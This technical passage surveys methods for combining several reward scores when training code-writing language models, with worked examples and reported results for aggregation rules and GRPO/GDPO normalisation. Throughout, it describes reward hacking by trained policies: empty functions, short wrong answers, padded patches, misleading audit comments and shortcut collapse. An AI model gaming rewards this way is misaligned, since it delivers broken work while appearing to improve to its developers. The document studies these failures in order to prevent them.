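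Finding good candidates is easier than ranking the whole list. The correlation between the reward model's ranking and the test results was about 0.44 for Themis-RM-8B and 0.50 to 0.54 for the 32B model, so many differences in reward between the 40 programs would be noise.

The other test used pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered to fool automated judges. Themis-RM-32B, the best model, scored the correct program higher in 81% to 83% of pairs, depending on the language, and the 8B model did so in 72% to 75%. The 0.6B model was close to chance, at 50% to 53%, although it gets 77% of ordinary correctness pairs right. This matters to developers who want to save computing time with a small reward model, because training rewards a policy for finding ways to fool the reward model. There was no similar test for readability or security.

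### Other ways to keep the criteria separate

A reward model can also produce several scores at once and learn how to weigh them. One example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It learns to predict 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, from numerical ratings instead of pairwise comparisons. Pairwise comparisons record only which answer was better, so a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 becomes the same kind of training example as a pair rated 2 and 3.

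A small gating network then takes the prompt and assigns each attribute a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It learns to set these weights from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so it can put more weight on safety when a prompt is likely to lead to a dangerous answer. Most of the attribute scores rose with the length of the answer, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, chosen to make the adjusted score uncorrelated with verbosity.

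ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model on which it was built. On the Themis benchmark, however, it gets 79.6% of correctness pairs right and only 58% to 65% of the pairs for each other criterion. The lower scores mostly reflect training data that weren't designed for those qualities in code, so they are weak evidence of how well the design would work with suitable ratings. One limitation of the design for code is that the weights depend on the prompt and not on the program, so for any given prompt the reward is still a weighted sum, in which one high score can offset a low one.

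Training a separate reward model for each purpose means that a weak one can make the combined score worse. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) averaged the scores of a Bradley–Terry model and a separate attribute model. Every output had to go through both models, and the attribute model was weaker because detailed ratings are scarce. In best-of-n sampling, where a policy generates n outputs and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, the average selected worse outputs than the Bradley–Terry model did alone.

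Giving one network both kinds of output worked better for best-of-n sampling and for PPO. Using only this network's Bradley–Terry output worked about as well as averaging the two outputs, so the benefit seems to come more from what the shared network learns about the attributes than from adding their scores together. That fits the Themis finding that training on several criteria improves each one. The experiments used small chat models and a larger reward model as the judge, so they are only indirect evidence about code.

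Another option is to train separate models and average their parameters. The Themis paper merged reward models that were each trained on one criterion. The merged model's accuracy was 77.1%, lower than that of the model trained only on correctness. The paper attributes this to Bradley–Terry training, which lets each model use its own scale, so the parameters don't combine well. The magnitude penalty was too weak to fix this.

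Merging policies has been more successful. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained copies of the same language model on different rewards and averaged their parameters. Changing the proportions in the average changes the trade-off between rewards without further training, whereas training on a weighted sum of rewards requires a new run for every set of weights. In two summarisation experiments, merging gave trade-offs about as good as weighted sums did, slightly worse on one dataset and slightly better on the other.

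Averaging the copies' parameters works when the copies stay close enough to each other, which a shared pretrained starting point helps to ensure. For code, each copy would also have to remain useful when trained on its own reward. A policy trained only on security might learn to write empty programs, and averaging it with a policy that writes working code would be unlikely to help. Developers could avoid this by including correctness in every copy's reward, but they would then still need a composite reward.

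### Why accuracy on pairs is not enough

A reward model can rank nearly every pair in a benchmark correctly and still be a bad target for training. Suppose one archive function in a thousand contains a comment claiming that experts have audited it, and the reward model scores any such function above all others. A random pair includes one of these functions only about 0.2% of the time, so the mistake hardly affects accuracy. But if a developer generates 1,000 functions and keeps the one with the highest score, that function will have the comment 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning would also make the comment more common.

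Benchmark accuracy can also be misleading because the benchmark's pairs may look quite different from what the policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that most benchmarks use outputs from sources other than the policy being trained, while training applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of outputs optimised against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different proportions of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the ground truth for evaluating the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and output quality was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, which changes the policy more aggressively. On code prompts, with accuracy also measured on code, the figures were 0.72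 and 0.53. Accuracy can therefore help weed out bad reward models, but models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a reward model was nearly as accurate as a single human judge. Optimising against it improved the summaries at first, but further optimisation made them worse.

Using several reward models helps only if they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size that differed only in their random seeds and were almost equally accurate. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds usually disagreed about which of 16 outputs was best, and training a policy on one of them increased the disagreement. An ensemble of five models produced better policies than a single model but did not stop reward hacking, because all five shared some mistakes. For example,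 summarisers trained for factual accuracy still wrote summaries that were too short. The five scores from a Themis model may share more errors than the models in these ensembles, because they all come from the same network. A misleading comment that raises the security score could therefore raise the others too.

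## Rules for turning several scores into one

A developer with separate scores for tests, readability and security needs an aggregation rule, the formula that combines these component rewards into the composite. The choice of rule hardly matters for a program that is good or bad in every way, because any sensible rule ranks it correctly. When programs do well on some qualities and badly on others, two rules can rank the same programs in opposite orders, so the choice of rule affects which programs training makes more likely.

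### Five rules and three programs

Suppose the policy writes three versions of the archive function, and each gets separate scores from 0 to 1 for tests, readability and security. Program A is correct but hard to read and only moderately secure, with scores of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.5. Program B is readable and secure but partly wrong, with scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. Program C is an empty function, which fails every test but has no confusing or vulnerable code, so it scores 0, 1.0 and 1.0.

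Let r₁ to rₙ be the component rewards, and let w₁ to wₙ be weights that add up to 1. Five common rules are:

- **Weighted sum:** R = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ
- **Product:** R = r₁ × … × rₙ
- **Minimum:** R = min(r₁, …, rₙ)
- **Gate:** R = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ if r₁ reaches a set level, and 0 otherwise
- **Concave transformation:** R = w₁f(r₁) + … + wₙf(rₙ), where f rises steeply at low scores and flattens at high ones, as a square root does

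The table applies them to the three programs, with equal weights wherever a rule has weights.

| Rule | A (correct but plain) | B (polished, partly wrong) | C (empty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Gate on passing all tests | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Concave transformation (square root) | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Under the weighted sum, the empty function scores higher than the correct program because its two perfect scores more than make up for its zero. This effect is called compensation. Its rate is fixed, so with equal weights a gain of 0.1 in readability always offsets a loss of 0.1 in tests, even if the program already fails most of them.

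The other rules limit how far a high score can make up for a low one. Under the product, halving one score cancels out doubling another, and nothing makes up for a zero. The minimum allows no compensation, so B would still score 0.60 even if its readability and security were perfect. Under the gate, readability and security can't make up for failed tests, but they can still offset each other. Under the square root, each further gain in one score makes up for less of a loss in another, which is enough here to put C last.

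Only the gate ranks A first, which is the right order for most code. The product and the minimum rank B first because its worst score is 0.6 and A's is 0.4. This treats a test score of 0.6 as better than a readability score of 0.4, but a function that fails 40% of its tests may lose files, while one that is hard to read still unpacks archives.

Like Program C, the programs written by a policy trained only on code quality were empty, as an earlier section described. Including correctness in the sum does not always prevent this kind of failure. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with an equal-weight sum of three rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Over five training steps, the average reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy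 fell from 26% to 9%. Most outputs had become short, correctly formatted wrong answers, with the same pattern of scores as the empty function.

Training on the sum of the accuracy, format and length rewards lowered Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%. The plain average of the three scores still rose from 46.0 to 75.4, so a developer who tracked only that average would have thought the model was improving. But the same sum raised the accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5% to 15.9%.

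Plain sums also work in some code experiments. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* used one to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After training, the model solved 65.3% of the problems in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python tasks, up from 46.0%. The paper doesn't compare the sum with a gate, and its results for general Python measure only correctness, so they can't show whether the other qualities improved.

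A sum is riskier when most of its components favour doing less. *Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) scores programs with a weighted sum of eight normalised measurements: correctness, running time, processor instructions, page faults, code length, the size of the parsed program and two measures of complexity. An empty function does best on every measurement except correctness. The score is used to guide a search among candidate programs, which has far fewer chances to find such a loophole than a training run would. The method increased the share of problems solved.

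Even a small bonus can lead a model to pad its output. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports trying a bonus for the number of patches, meant to get the model to suggest several related edits at once. Some models learned to add meaningless patches, such as trivial comments. The median acceptance rate was 30.7% for the nine candidates trained with versions of the bonus and 34.4% for the nine trained without it.

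### What each rule assumes about units

Even with equal weights, a score with a wider range can dominate a sum, as the previous section noted. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this problem in rewards based on written criteria, where a language model judges each criterion. Even if the judge correctly separates outputs that meet a criterion from those that don't, the gap between their scores can differ between criteria. Converting each score to a pass or a fail makes the gaps equal but creates many ties, and a group of outputs with the same total score provides no training signal for GRPO.

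The minimum depends most on comparable units, because it treats 0.6 for readability as equal to 0.6 for security. The product depends on them less, since multiplying every security score by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the order unchanged. But the product needs a meaningful zero and no negative scores, because two scores of −1 multiply to +1. One reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* avoids this by adding 1 to the correctness and speed scores before multiplying them.

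A gate needs only a sensible threshold. Tests supply an obvious one, but a Bradley–Terry reward model does not.

Putting scores on a common scale can bring back the problem a strict rule was meant to solve. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which trains a model to arrange lists of items, rescales each score within a group so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then raises any score below a small floor to that floor, so that one low score doesn't make the whole reward zero, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean, a product with the weights as exponents.

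Suppose the group consists of programs A, B and C, the weights are equal and the floor is 0.05. Without rescaling, the geometric means are 0.58, 0.79 and 0.37, so C, the empty function, comes last. A has the lowest readability and the lowest security in the group, so rescaling lowers both scores to the floor. A's reward falls to 0.14, while C still gets 0.37. The empty function now ranks above A because the other two programs score higher than A on those qualities.

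Few papers on code give enough detail to check for such effects. Masud and colleagues found that authors rarely state whether they normalised scores before adding them, and recommend reporting this along with how much the results change with the weights.

### What weights cannot do

Better weights would fix the three-program example. If tests have a weight of 0.6 and the other two qualities 0.2 each, A scores 0.78, B 0.72 and C 0.40. But these weights work for these three programs and may fail for others.

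Guaranteeing that a program that passes every test outscores any program that fails one can require a very large weight on tests. With 20 tests, failing one lowers the total by a twentieth of the weight on tests, while the other scores can raise it by as much as their combined weight. The weight on tests therefore has to exceed 20/21, which leaves less than 5% for readability and security together. If the test score is all-or-nothing, any weight above one half is enough. *CorrGRPO* computes such a score by multiplying together a 1 for each test passed and a 0 for each test failed.

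Some programs cannot get the highest reward from a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose three programs score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on correctness and security. If correctness has weight w and security has weight 1 − w, their rewards are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme programs always beats the balanced one. The minimum gives the three programs 0, 0 and 0.45, and the product gives 0, 0 and 0.20, so the balanced program ranks first under both.

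Each choice of weights defines a set of parallel straight lines, and the program on the outermost line wins. The balanced program lies just inside the line that joins the two extremes, so no choice of weights makes it the winner. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives the general result that fixed weights can find only the options on the parts of the Pareto front that bulge outwards. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option beats on every quality.

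Average scores can hide the problem. Suppose a policy writes the (1, 0) program half the time and the (0, 1) program the other half. Each user receives a program that is either insecure or broken, but the policy's average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which look balanced and better than those of a policy that always writes the (0.45, 0.45) program.

A strict rule therefore has to apply to each program before any averaging. If a developer averages the scores over a batch and then takes the minimum, the alternating policy again scores higher, 0.5 to 0.45.

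Changing the weights during training doesn't solve this either. Yuan and colleagues' method gives more weight to rewards that lag behind the others, fluctuate or stop improving. In their mathematics experiment, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B to 60.7%, well above the result with fixed weights, though the model did less well on format and length. But when a policy alternates evenly between the two extremes, both qualities have the same average and variability, so they get the same weight, and the balanced program still scores lower than either extreme.

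### Adding scores so that every property counts

Taking the product or the minimum of the scores can express the idea that a program should be good in every way, but neither suits raw Bradley–Terry scores, because their zero point is arbitrary. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) starts from an explicit goal and derives a rule for combining such scores.

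They begin with one property. The goal is a policy that takes the starting policy, π₀, and makes each output more or less likely according to the probability that it is good:

target(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. For any reward u, a standard result gives the policy that maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

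π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(u(x, y) / β)

The two expressions match if u is the logarithm of the probability that the output is good. To calculate that probability, the team counts an output as good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference output. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability as σ(r − r_ref), where r and r_ref are the reward model's scores for the output and the reference. The reward for one property is therefore

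u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Subtracting the reference score also deals with the arbitrary zero, because any constant that the reward model adds for a given prompt cancels out.

With several properties, the goal becomes an output that is good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

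u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ,ref)

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two outputs. One has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on each of two properties, and the other has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Raw Bradley–Terry scores, measured from the reference, are the logarithms of the odds, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the odds. The odds multiply to 81 for both outputs (9 × 9, and about 0.82 × 99), so a sum of raw scores rates them equally. The probabilities multiply to 0.81 and 0.45, so with β set to 1 the new rule favours the balanced output by a factor of 1.8.

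The rule also gives less credit for improving something that is already good. If one output has a 0.99 probability of beating the reference and another has 0.999, the raw score makes the second about ten times likelier relative to the first, but the transformed score makes it only 1% likelier. An output that matches the reference on one property can gain at most 0.69 on that property, however much it improves, which limits how far a high score can offset a low one. Some offsetting remains because the function is almost a straight line well below the reference, so two poor scores still trade off nearly one for one.

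The reference affects how much each property counts, as weights do in a sum. A lower reference is easier to exceed, so the reward for that property levels off sooner and training concentrates on the others. For archive functions, the security reference could be a version that a reviewer considers just safe enough to ship.

To test the rule, the team trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, using a separate reward model for each property. They compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weightings. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting policy's median on both properties. Training on the transformed sum produced more wins at every strength of KL penalty. With weak penalties, results from the raw sum got worse as the policy moved further from its starting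 point, while results from the transformed sum held up much better.

The transformed sum also did better in best-of-n sampling and when the policy had barely moved, where there is little room for reward hacking. The team reasonably attributes that part of the gain to the balance between properties. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the training rewards, so it may make some of the same mistakes. The experiment also did not involve code.

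The independence assumption applies to the judgements of a single output, not across outputs. It causes no problem when the result of every check is certain, because multiplying zeros and ones correctly identifies the programs that pass everything. It can fail when the results are uncertain. Suppose an archive function calls a helper whose code is not in the reward model's input. If the helper cleans file names properly, the function is both correct and secure, and otherwise it is neither. A model that treats the two cases as equally likely gives each property a probability of 0.5. The probability that the function has both properties is also 0.5, but multiplying the scores gives 0.25, which penalises the function twice for the same uncertainty.

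*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses such cases by modelling which criteria depend on others before calculating the reward. A developer has to specify or infer those dependencies, which adds another possible source of error.

### Making low scores cost more

A simpler alternative is to change the slope of each score at a threshold. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from the Inada conditions, which are assumptions economists make about utility. Under them, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last, and its value falls towards zero when a person has a great deal and grows without limit when they have almost none.

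Their transformation has a threshold τ, a penalty factor k and a curvature γ. With γ = 1, the value they chose, it is

f(r) = ln(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, and k(r − τ) otherwise.

Above the threshold, further improvement adds less and less reward. Below it, every lost point lowers the reward by k. This penalty is linear and never becomes infinite, so the function follows the Inada conditions only loosely. With a threshold of 0.5 for every score and k = 2, programs A, B and C from the first example get totals of 0.21, 0.77 and −0.19. The empty function (C) is last, but the partly wrong program (B) still scores higher than the correct one (A).

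The team trained the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on helpfulness and harmlessness, transforming only the harmlessness score, with τ = 0 and k = 2. A larger Gemma model then compared its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, 55% of comparisons were ties, and the model trained with the transformation won 75% of the rest. It won 52% on helpfulness, so it was more harmless without being less helpful. The model trained on the plain sum also padded its answers with irrelevant medical disclaimers and cheerful sign-offs, which were less of a problem with the transformation.

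The steeper penalty seems to matter more than the flattening above the threshold. Keeping only the penalty gave win rates of 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness, about as good on average as with both. With only the flattening, the model won 88% of the untied comparisons on harmlessness but only 7% on helpfulness, because it often avoided the question. That result is hard to explain, since reducing the reward for very harmless answers should have made helpfulness more important. The paper gives one result for each setting, so chance in training may partly explain it.

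The two transformations also differ in how they set thresholds. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use the same threshold for every prompt and call this more principled and scalable than a reference that depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried a fixed reference of zero with their log-sigmoid function and found that it did worse than the raw score. For code, whether a fixed threshold works probably depends on the scorer. Unlike a test pass rate of 0.8, a readability score of 0.8 from a Bradley–Terry model doesn't have the same meaning for every prompt.

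### What strict rules cost

Strict rules often give the policy less to learn from. Suppose a policy solves a hard task 1% of the time and GRPO compares eight programs at once. In 92% of groups, no program is correct. A gate that requires passing all tests then gives all eight programs zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

Many developers therefore give partial credit. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) sets rewards in steps. A program gets −0.05 if the harness cannot extract any code, 0 if the code does not compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if it runs but gives the wrong output. A correct program gets at least 0.15, and more if it is fast. Every correct program therefore scores higher than every failed one, and failed programs still get different scores depending on how they failed. But the steps are coarse, so an empty function that compiles and runs would get the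 same 0.10 as program B, which passes most of its tests.

Partial credit can also encourage a model to keep writing partly correct programs. *COBALT* (2026), a method for training models to write code over several attempts, reports this effect from early trials in which the reward was the share of tests passed. It switched to a stepped reward: 1.0 for passing every test, 0.2 for passing at least half, 0 for passing some but fewer than half, and −0.1 for passing none.

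*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. In the simplest case it analyses, the upward pressure on an output's probability equals its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a policy writes a certain partly correct program 30% of the time and a fully correct one 1% of the time, with rewards of 0.6 and 1, and everything else earns zero. The average reward is 0.19, so the pressure is 0.30 × 0.41 = 0.123 on the partly correct program and 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.008 on the correct one. The pressure on the partly correct program is about 15 times as large because the policy already writes it much more often.

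Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time when the policy is drawn to a mediocre output. Giving that output a low reward can then speed up learning, even though the reward understates its quality. Their proof assumes a simplified policy and exact gradients, so it leaves out the main drawback of all-or-nothing rewards, which is that a real training run may never sample a correct program.

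Whether partial credit helps depends on how often the policy already succeeds. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that adding other rewards to an execution reward usually hurt one diffusion model and helped another. Diffusion models refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. With a reward based only on running the code, DiffuCoder scored 14.9 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. Most composites that added rewards for format, syntax, static checks or similarity to a known solution lowered its score to between 8.4 and 10.8. Dream-Coder collapsed to 3.6 with the execution reward alone but reached 11.1 with all the extra components.

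Evidence on whether non-linear rules make training less stable is mixed. In *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules, an ordinary average improved the easy properties at the expense of others, and non-linear rules gave steadier training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that every non-linear rule it tried made PPO worse. The results may differ because the rules were applied at different points in training. At least one of the rules that failed combined PPO's separate losses for each objective, which interfered with PPO's cap on the size of updates. A developer can avoid that problem by calculating the composite first and giving PPO a single reward.

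Stricter rules may also lower the average score slightly while reducing serious failures. *FACES* (2026), which concerns chatbots for emotional support, applied four rules to the same candidate replies and kept the top quarter under each. Critical failures occurred in 2.4% of the replies kept under the equal-weight average and in none of those kept under the geometric mean, the minimum or a gate. Average quality was slightly lower under the geometric mean and the minimum than under the equal-weight average, and it was highest under the gate. The comparison covered only reply selection, so it doesn't show what a policy would learn under each rule.

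A middle course is to group related qualities, require every criterion within a group to hold, and then add up the group scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) does this for medical advice.

Strict rules also magnify the mistakes of harsh scorers. Suppose three scorers each mistakenly and independently give a zero to 5% of good programs. Then 14% of good programs get no reward under the product or the minimum, while one such mistake removes a third of the reward under an equal-weight sum. Strict rules reduce the harm from the opposite mistake. If a security scorer wrongly gives full marks to a dangerous program, a weighted sum rises by the error times that scorer's weight, but the minimum can rise only to the next-lowest score.

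A gate concentrates the risk in one scorer, so the tests and the machines that run them have to be reliable. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent whose main reward requires the program to pass every test, with penalties for poor working habits and some credit for failed attempts that make progress. While training an earlier version, the team blamed slow progress and crashes on the learning algorithm. An audit then found that the sandbox where the code ran had caused at least one failure in about 16% of attempts. In 6% to 7% of samples, wrong settings had corrupted the test results and effectively reversed the reward. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

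## How the training algorithm changes the balance

With equal weights, a one-point gain in the test score adds as much to the reward as a one-point gain in the readability score, but the policy may still learn far more from one than from the other. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between outputs for the same prompt, so a component that hardly varies among those outputs has little effect on training, whatever its weight. Policies also tend to raise the easiest component first, sometimes lowering a harder one in the process.

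### Equal weights, unequal pull

Suppose the policy writes four archive functions. Their test scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their readability scores are 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the totals are 1.6, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.5, which GRPO converts to advantages of about +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. Passing the tests raises a function's advantage by about 2, while scoring 0.6 instead of 0.5 for readability raises it by about 0.2.

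If all four functions pass, only readability varies. The standard deviation is about ten times smaller than before, so the same gap in readability counts about ten times as much, and the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Halving the weight on readability would not change these advantages, because GRPO would divide the halved differences by a halved standard deviation.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give a general formula. For a large group, the correlation between component i and the advantage is

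correlation = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ × σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the component's standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the component's covariances with the others. If the components are uncorrelated, the expression reduces to σᵢ/σ, which is 0.995 for tests and 0.10 for readability in the first group above. A component that rises and falls with the others has more influence than its own variation would give it.

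The team tested this on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability, whose scores varied more. Training with GRPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of its outputs were in simplified English, which the readability scorer rated almost perfect. A separate language model, whose verdicts were not part of the reward, preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the team divided each reward by its standard deviation before adding them, that figure rose to 68.8%, and both scores improved slightly.

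### Normalising each reward before adding

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem with GRPO. Suppose a group has two outputs, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards for a total of 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages are the same. (The team divides by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by n would give advantages of −1 and +1.) So when the other function in the group is neither correct nor secure, an archive function that is both gets no more credit than one that is only correct.

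GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) reverses the order of the steps. It normalises each reward within the group, then adds the results:

Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / (group standard deviation of rₖ)

A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ

It then normalises A again across all the outputs in the training batch, so that the updates don't grow as developers add rewards. Without this last step, some runs failed to converge. MO-GRPO had already used the per-reward normalisation, but with equal weights and without the batch step. Before that step, the two-output example gives:

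| Totals of the two outputs | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Equal totals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO preserves the difference between outputs that score well on one reward and outputs that score well on both. It can also give different advantages to outputs with equal total rewards, but the paper's example of this fails. In the example, three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each reward gives non-zero advantages, but the two sets are equal and opposite, so they cancel when added with equal weights.

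The separation does appear when one reward is rarer than the other. Suppose one of four archive functions is correct but insecure, two are secure but broken, and the last is neither correct nor secure. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.58. GDPO gives the correct function 0.73 and the two secure ones 0.42, because fewer functions passed the tests than were secure.

Whether GDPO improves on GRPO depends on what the developer meant by the weights. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), on training models to caption images, proves that GRPO can't distinguish between outputs with the same total reward, and treats this as a defect. But a developer who chose a plain sum has already decided that those outputs are equally good. GRPO keeps the trade-off between components that the developer set, and lets each component's influence on training vary. GDPO evens out that influence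 within each group, which changes the trade-off from prompt to prompt because the effective weight on a raw score becomes wₖ divided by the score's standard deviation in that group. *Plan-R1* (2025), on planning vehicle movements, makes a related objection to GRPO's own divisor, warning that it can distort training when the scales of the rewards encode priorities.

Switching from GRPO to GDPO can change which programs training encourages, as the three archive functions from the previous section show. With equal weights, GRPO gives the correct but plain program an advantage of −0.93, the polished but partly wrong one +1.39, and the empty function −0.46. GDPO gives them −1.65, +1.13 and +0.52 before the batch step, which does not change the signs. The test scores had the widest spread, so normalising reduces their influence the most, and training with GDPO would make the empty function more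 likely.

### When one reward is easier than the other

Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments show what can happen when one reward is much easier to earn than another. They trained three models with one reward for solving a competition problem correctly and an easier one for keeping the response to at most 4,000 tokens. With both algorithms, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while its correctness score dropped at first. Correctness then recovered and kept improving with GDPO, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the final accuracy was 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The original model had scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its responses exceeded the length limit, compared with 6.5% after training with GDPO and 10.8% with GRPO.

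As a remedy, the team lowered the weight on length for the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points with either algorithm. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

GRPO's divisor can cancel a weight, as in the group where every function passed, but that can't fully explain why changing the weight had so little effect, because GDPO applies the weights after normalising within the group and its results barely changed either. More likely, a lower weight mainly slows the policy's progress towards short answers, and 500 steps were still enough to reach them.

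The team then paid for shortness only when the answer was also correct, which is a gate on the length reward:

length reward = 1 if the response is within the limit and correct, and 0 otherwise.

This changed the behaviour far more, as the AIME results for the 7B model show:

| | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
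| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Conditioning the reward improved accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO, more than the 2.9 points gained by switching from GRPO to GDPO with the ordinary reward. The weights also began to work as intended. Lowering the weight on the conditioned reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses. Part of the gain may come from a larger incentive to be correct. A short correct answer earns one point more than a short wrong one with the ordinary reward, and two points more with the conditioned reward.

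Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that training can favour the easier of two rewards even when both are sound measures. Suppose a shortcut always earns the secondary reward, an honest attempt earns the main reward 90% of the time, and nothing earns both. The shortcut then averages 1 point and the honest attempt 0.9. In a simplified model of GRPO that follows the average update exactly, the policy ends up always taking the shortcut, even if it starts out making honest attempts more often. The theorem covers every increasing rule that treats the two rewards alike. In the team's experiments, MO-GRPO collapsed in the same way.

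In that example, the honest attempt would earn more reward if the secondary reward had any weight below 0.9. But a real policy's success rate differs between prompts and changes during training, so developers don't know the safe weight in advance. Li and colleagues found that a lower weight delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and that a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. A gate on the main reward worked much better. With a reward for brevity, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts when trained with the gate, compared with 22.0% when trained on the sum of the rewards.

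Weights sometimes work without a gate between the two qualities. In *Decomposer*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used GDPO to train models that turn recorded notes into programs in Strudel, a language for composing music. One reward measured how faithfully the program reproduced the notes, and the other used a 12-item checklist to measure readability. With no weight on readability, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote long programs that listed notes one by one. Raising the weight made the code more readable but less faithful, and the team chose to give readability half the weight of faithfulness. Both rewards required a program that compiled, so broken code could not earn readability points. It probably helped that neither score came near its maximum, because a weight has more to trade off when both qualities are still hard to improve.

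### Two and three rewards for code

For their code experiment, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 programming problems. The main reward was the share of tests passed. The second was the conditioned length reward, given only if the program passed every test. Some runs added a third, a "bug" reward of 1 for any program that compiled and ran without an error, even if its output was wrong. The table shows the results on four sets of problems.

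| Problems and measure | GRPO, two rewards | GDPO, two rewards | GRPO, three rewards | GDPO, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps: tests passed | 67.2% | 68.3% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Apps: too long | 5.2% | 5.0% | 11.2% | 8.5% |
| Apps: errors | 25.0% | 23.5% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| CodeContests: tests passed | 63.2% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
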